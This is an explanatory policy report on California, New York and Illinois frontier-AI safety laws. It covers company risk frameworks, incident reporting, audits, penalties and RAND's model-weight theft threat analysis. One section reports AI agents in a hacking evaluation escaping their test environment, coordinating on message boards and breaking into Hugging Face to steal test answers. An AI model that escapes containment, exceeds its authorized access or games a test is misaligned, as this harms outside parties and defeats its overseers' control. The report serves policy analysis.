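Across all 65 criteria, the imaginary company would score 54%, three times the median, so most developers could improve a good deal by copying their competitors. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long-established practices. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

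The frameworks were often worded too loosely to check. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow companies to lower their standards together. On loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks were more useful to the companies than to outsiders who wanted to hold them to account.

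A framework with a low score could still comply with SB 53, because the criteria are much more demanding than the statute, which does not require a company to quantify the risk it accepts. The researchers scored the written frameworks, not how well companies followed them. Their results mainly show how vague a framework can be while still covering many of the subjects on California's list.

### How companies revise them

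Zhu studied what happens to companies' commitments after publication. The study traced 710 entries through twelve revisions, matching each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recording those that companies had added. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, such as a "must" that became a "may". Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned about the change.

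For eight of the twelve revisions, the company had published an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of them at all. Another 134 appeared only in general terms, for instance in a remark that procedures had changed. Zhu calls the combined share the strict "silent revision rate":

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

If vague mentions count as disclosure, the rate falls to 30%.

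Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments went unreported, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rate of progress in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

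The strict rate did not visibly improve after SB 53 began requiring companies to justify changes. It was 60% in the three revisions that companies completed before 2026 and 67% in the five they completed afterwards, but these are too few to show any effect of the law. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. This would violate SB 53 only if xAI uses the document as its framework under the law and the changes together amount to a "material modification". Zhu alleges no violation and notes that unreported changes are not evidence that a company meant to hide them.

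Zhu is the sole author, and no other person independently coded the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, which is a possible conflict of interest because the study includes frameworks from Anthropic, Claude's developer. The ratings were consistent on which changes were material, but less consistent on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. The study mostly tracks voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which may differ from the documents companies use to comply with state law.

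Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their policies and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, or to publish a marked-up copy showing all the edits. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of the seven policy revisions Zhu lists, but not for version 3.0, the largest. In the one marked-up revision Zhu traced, the copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out or obscured two of them.

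### Whether a company can be bound by its own rules

One objection to SB 53 is that it lets companies write the standard by which the state will judge them. A developer can comply fully and remain dangerous if it sets its capability thresholds very high or promises very little. The law's defenders reply that publication turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, sets out a division of work in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

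The reply holds for precise commitments. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named test until two outside laboratories have approved its safeguards, while another promises to "consider outside review as appropriate". A prosecutor could prove a breach of the first promise with a test result and a release date, but would find it very hard to prove a breach of the second. The duty to comply exposes the more careful company to greater legal risk and gives both a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate a framework.

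A company can also change a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. It must then publish a justification, but nobody has to accept it. However, the weakening that Zhu found is not obviously a reaction to legal liability. Across all twelve revisions, weakenings and removals made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards.

A legislature could reduce the incentive to write vaguely by requiring more detail, as New York does, or by setting some of the rules itself. OpenAI asked California to do the latter in August 2026, after AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security. This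 duty would apply whatever a developer had written in its framework.

Even without such rules, officials can compare a vague framework with other companies' frameworks and ask why one developer has no threshold for a risk that its competitors measure. The ban on misleading statements also limits how far a company can exaggerate what a weak commitment achieves. But these are mostly ways of obtaining information, and they do not oblige a developer to adopt a safeguard it has never promised. *Trust but Verify* says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

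## What developers must report to governments, and who checks it

The three state laws also require two kinds of report that the public does not see. Every frontier developer must report certain incidents to the state, and large frontier developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In California, both go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has opened a confidential channel for them, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's reports will go to its new AI office. Illinois's will go to the state's emergency management agency, and its incident reports will also go to the Attorney General.

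### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025):

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
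- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of model weights to California only if someone is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's strongest model, the developer would have no immediate duty to report it. The duty could arise later if someone used the copy to injure people, but the developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, so it might never learn that its model was involved.

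The bill text from the New York State Senate and the Act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it both include California's condition that unauthorized access "results in death or bodily injury".

Of the four kinds of incident, only deception of the developer can be reportable before any harm occurs. That is narrow for a law meant to inform the government. In a commentary on the three laws, the Institute for Law and AI argues that mandatory reporting helps close the gap between what companies and governments know about AI, and that real incidents can settle disagreements that theory cannot. Near misses would help in the same way. A developer that stops an escaped model just before it does any damage has learned something that other developers and the state would want to know, but it usually doesn't have to report it.

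### Deadlines

Illinois's reporting deadline is 72 hours under the enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, though some commentators have given it as 15 days. The table compares the state deadlines with those in the EU's Code of Practice, which signatories follow to meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
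| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
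| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European list includes stolen weights as a separate category, even if no one is injured. In the states, the 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles AI reports.

When the reporting period starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's begins when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a period of 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

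Suppose a developer finds logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a model has been deceiving its monitoring system, and an internal investigation confirms this on 20 March. The Illinois report is due on 4 March. A developer might argue that New York's is due on 23 March and California's on 4 April, because it only determined or discovered the incident when the investigation ended. Regulators would probably dislike this argument, but the wording of the laws does not rule it out.

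An incident report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may add to it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials have to review only the reports from developers.

Developers may eventually be able to satisfy several governments with one report. Each state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule meets the state's requirement by complying with it. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of the report at the same time. In Illinois, a designated federal rule could replace all the duties in the state's Act, but only if it also required equivalent independent audits.

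### Risks from internal use

A transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model, so the states separately require large frontier developers to submit a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

California lets a company choose a different schedule for sending assessment summaries if it notifies OES in writing, while New York's office must agree to the schedule. Neither law requires a minimum number of assessments or sets a standard for how thorough they must be. A company that rarely assesses its internal use will have little to send, unless its own framework commits it to doing more.

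All three states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also be more candid when competitors cannot read their reports. Illinois's exemption for employees' reports seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to Section 30 of the Act, which covers duties under other laws, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

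The public will instead get yearly reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The first reports are due on 1 January of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that almost any detail could identify the company, so these reports may contain little beyond the number of incidents. California's reports don't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

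### The Hugging Face intrusion

The definitions had their first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. KQED reported that OpenAI traced the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them took part in the attack, in effect to steal the answers to the test.

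At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Institute for Law and AI says it is "far from clear" whether the intrusion was reportable under the state laws.

The provisions on stolen weights and on loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured. Published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so neither provision applies, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents.

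The provision on catastrophic risk fits the agents' conduct better, because the law lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the provision naturally reads as requiring harm on the scale the law defines, which is more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the accounts suggests that such harm occurred. A fall in a company's share price would not count, because the law excludes lost equity value. On a looser reading, a smaller harm would be enough if the same event could foreseeably have led to a catastrophe.

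That leaves deception, the most plausible route. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through message boards without humans. A lawyer for the state could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the test environment. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a security flaw is not deception. The exception for tests would not clearly protect the company, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question, and this one measured hacking skill rather than willingness to deceive OpenAI. The company's best argument is that the incident did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is reasonable on that view, although an unrequested attack on a real company is at least some evidence of such an increase.

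Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the public learned of OpenAI's role a few days later from OpenAI itself. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators later published the details. No report under SB 53 is publicly known, but one would have been confidential. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. It also cites Politico's reporting that the OpenAI incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

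The New York and Illinois laws would not have closed the gap, because they use the same definitions and only shorten the deadlines. Europe's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, fits the intrusion much better. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September the lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the events "a warning shot" and asked the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact. A pact would be quicker than new legislation, but the companies would have to agree to it. Governor Newsom's executive order that month asked for advice on broadening the definition of a reportable incident, which addresses the gap more directly.

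### Independent audits in Illinois

Officials cannot easily tell whether a company's summary is accurate. SB 53 requires OES to review incident reports but gives it no power of its own to inspect models or demand records. Illinois is the first state to require an independent party to examine companies from the inside (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

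The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder for auditors to check each other's work or return to a document if questions come up later.

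The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have to decide how thoroughly to assess them.

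Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy that it has redacted, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report under the Act, but the permitted redactions still apply. Nobody outside the developer and the audit firm may therefore ever read the full text, unless the state obtains it another way, such as through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

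The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but not the section that requires companies to report incidents. The auditor therefore does not have to decide whether the company should have reported an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor who checks whether the company follows it will see some of the records relevant to that decision.

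### What an audit can establish

A compliance audit can show that a company did what it promised. If the company's framework requires two senior managers to approve each release, the auditor can look for the approvals. If it restricts access to weight files to a list of named employees, the auditor can compare the list with the access logs. Without such an audit, a company can claim to follow its framework and no one outside can contradict it.

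Auditors usually examine a sample of records, so they can miss rare breaches. Suppose a company fails to follow its procedure in 5% of cases, and the auditor examines 30 cases at random. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

If the company fails in only 1% of cases, the chance drops to about 26%. With catastrophic risk, a rare failure may be the one that matters, so an auditor would do better to check every release decision for the strongest models and sample only routine records.

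An audit of this kind cannot show that a model is safe. A company that fully complies with a weak framework will receive a good report. The auditor can establish that the company ran its biological tests and recorded the results honestly, but not that the tests would have found a dangerous ability. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release, when the company may have already replaced it.

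*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more demanding standard, in which third parties verify companies' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, and evaluate the companies' systems and practices as well as their paperwork. Its proposed assurance levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The Illinois law could support a fairly thorough audit, because the phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" is broad. It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the profession is still developing them for this field, and the first few audits may well set them in practice.

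SB 53 does not require audits. In September 2026, California passed AB 1405, which concerns the enrollment of AI auditors with the state, and SB 813, which concerns independent organizations that verify AI systems. Such measures can help a company or regulator find a qualified auditor and complain about a bad one, but they do not replace a requirement to hire one.

At the federal level, outside auditing depends on a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord may still have some legal effect through the states' ban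 on misleading statements. In California, a company could face a penalty for falsely telling the public that its auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that an auditor would not think to ask about. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but does not mention journalists.

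This part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly. It counts stolen weights if the theft leads to death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". The broader definition changes who is protected but not what the company must report. An engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of weights has a stronger claim to be a covered employee, but the company still has no duty to report a theft that causes no death or injury.

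Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who raised the concern every month, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the employee has accused.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to, for example, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order a temporary remedy before the case ends, and can make the company pay the employee's lawyer's fees if the employee wins.

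Illinois copied the main protections and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, not just safety staff, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The amendment does not name the permitted recipients, so it might even cover a disclosure to the press. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labor law. California's general law also still protects employees outside the safety teams who report violations.

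### Penalties and enforcement

In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the AI law. The grounds are much the same: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Illinois also includes failing to commission an audit.

| | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
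| California | $1 million per violation |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they face no fine under these provisions if they don't.

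State penalties are small for a large developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion would risk at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois, compared with up to $600 million in the EU. The state penalties could add up if courts counted each day or each missing document as a separate violation, which the laws leave open. The publicity of a lawsuit, or the internal documents that might emerge in one, would probably harm a company more than the state penalties.

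The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power over a model. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices should be able to pay for at least some expertise.

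The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. A watchdog group claimed the release violated the law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The dispute was partly about a statement in the model's safety report that OpenAI said it had meant as a clarification. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

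The Attorney General appears to have filed no public lawsuit under SB 53 since. This could mean that companies are complying, that the office is investigating quietly, or that it lacks the staff or evidence to bring a case. The Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due on 1 January 2027, may provide more information.

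## Who might steal model weights, and how

The duties described so far apply only to developers, so a thief who copies a frontier model does not have to publish a framework or report incidents. The likelihood of such a theft depends on who wants the weights and what resources they have. The most detailed public study of this question is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote for RAND, a nonprofit research organization.

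RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. The researchers defined five classes of attacker and 38 methods of attack, or attack vectors, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. Attackers have already used most of these methods. The list also includes a few that experts considered likely to emerge or knew from cases that are not public.

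### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
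| OC3 | Criminal groups and industrial spies; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have much less money and expertise than criminal groups, but they already have access to the company's systems. RAND puts both in the same class because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment.

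OC4 and OC5 attackers also have legal protection at home and can intercept communications. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations worldwide reach OC5. A company therefore faces an OC5 attack only if a state considers its model one of the most important targets in the world. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such an operation as staffed by hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human agents, who could attack in several ways at once over years.

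### Methods of attack

RAND sorts the 38 methods into nine categories.

| Category | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploits software flaws to run programs on the company's machines. Some are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains a real user's login, for example by deceiving an employee, and then extends the access it gives. |
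| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that checks who may enter, for example through a flaw in its encryption. |
| Bypassing security | 3 | Avoids the main defenses by finding a badly configured system or a less protected copy of the data. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits the software that runs AI models, or imitates a model from its answers. |
| Access to data or networks | 3 | Intercepts communications, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or reaches a network with no outside connection. |
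| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the equipment in person. The methods range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises the company's suppliers or the equipment and software they provide. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails employees, or gets an agent hired. |

The experts' estimates of the chance of success rise steeply from one class to the next. They are scored from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering a range of 20 percentage points.

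| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No method scores 5 for OC1 or OC2, but two do for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. A company that wants to keep out the most capable states therefore has to defend against many methods that would each probably work against ordinary security.

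The scores are expert judgments, and they are not exact averages because some experts gave only ranges or comments and most commented on a minority of the methods. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but agreed much less about spying, physical intrusion and what states can do.

The scores are also for a target with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several steps. If it took three, each with a 70% chance of success, the attempt would succeed about 34% of the time. But a state can try repeatedly, and RAND warns that its estimates may be too low because many advanced attacks never become public.

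The estimates date from 2024, and AI may have changed what a small group can do since then. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, AI agents did the hacking themselves. As these agents improve, the number of people in an operation may become a less reliable measure of what it can do.

### Why weights are hard to guard

Model weights are hard to lock away because they are useful only when loaded on chips. A company that serves a trillion-weight model from 10,000 chips, at about twenty chips per copy, has about 500 copies in use. The machines are also difficult to isolate because customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour.

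Many people need some form of access to the weights, such as the researchers who train and test the model, the engineers who keep it running and the technicians who maintain the hardware. If the developer rents its chips, some of these people work for a cloud company. The developer has to protect every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one.

The size of the weights file helps defenders a little, because copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and someone watching the network might notice. RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize, or its training data, much of which comes from public sources. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can give them access without letting them copy the weights.

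### The public record

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case in which a model among the most capable of its time became permanently public. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had legitimate access.

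The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a developer may not notice a theft and the state laws rarely require it to report one. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved technical know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan said it just needed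 to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge to make it seem that Ding was in the office.

Ding fits RAND's description of an insider with few resources but good access. His method would have been harder to use on weights because the files are much larger. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of material, which would take up perhaps 6 megabytes as plain text. A 2-terabyte model is about 300,000 times that size.

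In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

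The US State Department then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three Chinese entities linked to it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The case illustrates how hard it can be to prove that a theft was meant to help a state, even when the thief and the stolen files are known.

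Official warnings have mostly concerned hacking in general. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Former officials have been more specific about AI companies. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do "a lot more" and that the government should require it.

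### Stealing methods instead of models

A company or government that wants to build its own models may gain more from a competitor's methods than from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's threat model to "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Drawing on consultations with 20 experts, it identifies 44 attack vectors, six of which are specific to insights. Most of those six involve watching, overhearing or questioning people.

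Insights are harder to protect because they exist in many places, including code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some are short enough to explain in a conversation. Participants in the study's workshop said even the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. They thought even an amateur could exploit some common mistakes, such as leaving passwords exposed.

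Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but a stolen insight may be usable in every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication could have made all their later models more useful. But to benefit from an insight, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. The insight may also be valuable for only weeks if other researchers find the same technique. The two kinds of theft overlap, since a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it.

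### Alleged distillation campaigns

Distillation uses the stronger model's answers, which a developer can collect through ordinary customer accounts, so better protection of the weights does not prevent it. RAND includes distillation among its AI-specific attacks. In 2024, its experts gave even OC5 attackers only a 40–60% chance of success, but RAND marked the method as one that could change very rapidly.

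American companies have alleged that competitors train on their models' outputs on a large scale. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. The allegations rest largely on the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

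If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that leading models used in pre-training around 2025. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could help in later stages of training, for example to teach a model to write code. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller still has to train a capable model of its own.

### How much a theft would matter

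Sceptics argue that stolen weights lose their value too quickly to justify great effort. If open-weight models match a closed model after six months, and a thief needs two months to copy the weights and start using them, the thief has a four-month advantage before anyone can download an equally good model for free.

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had hacking abilities in the same class as its own Mythos model (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). If that is right, someone who wanted a model for hacking would have had little reason to steal Mythos by then. But the claim comes from a competitor of Zhipu AI and covers only hacking.

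A few months can still matter a great deal if defenders need that time to prepare. On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries could use it before banks and governments had replaced their vulnerable encryption, even if an open-weight model could do the same half a year later.

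The advantage also lasts longer if the thief keeps access to the developer's systems and can copy each new model as it appears. Developers sometimes use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a thief may get further ahead of open-weight models than a comparison of released models suggests.

The gap between open and closed models may not stay short. A short gap depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and perhaps partly on distillation, which closed developers are trying to prevent. Nevo was always mainly concerned about future models. In an interview about RAND's 2023 interim report, he said it was plausible that models would become significant for national security within two years (VentureBeat, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

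The sceptical argument is strongest when applied to criminals and other attackers with modest resources, who are the least able to steal a frontier model and may find a free one good enough. It is weaker for a state that wants a capability before its opponents can defend against it, and such a state is also the most likely to succeed in stealing a model.

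## How model weights can be protected against state actors

A company cannot afford to defend its weights against every possible attacker from the start, so it has to decide which attackers to stop. RAND's recommendations therefore define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, and suggest minimum measures for each level.

### Five security levels

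Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, a search for stray copies, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, a program against insider threats |
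| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Separate storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, a ban on phones |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, armed guards, no one alone with the system, very few trusted suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and RAND's experts largely agreed about them. A company at SL1 gets much of its protection from its cloud provider, whose data centres already have guards and locks. RAND advises such a company to buy standard security products, because products it builds itself are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. At SL2, the company has to apply the same good practice everywhere, leaving no server or email account unprotected. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

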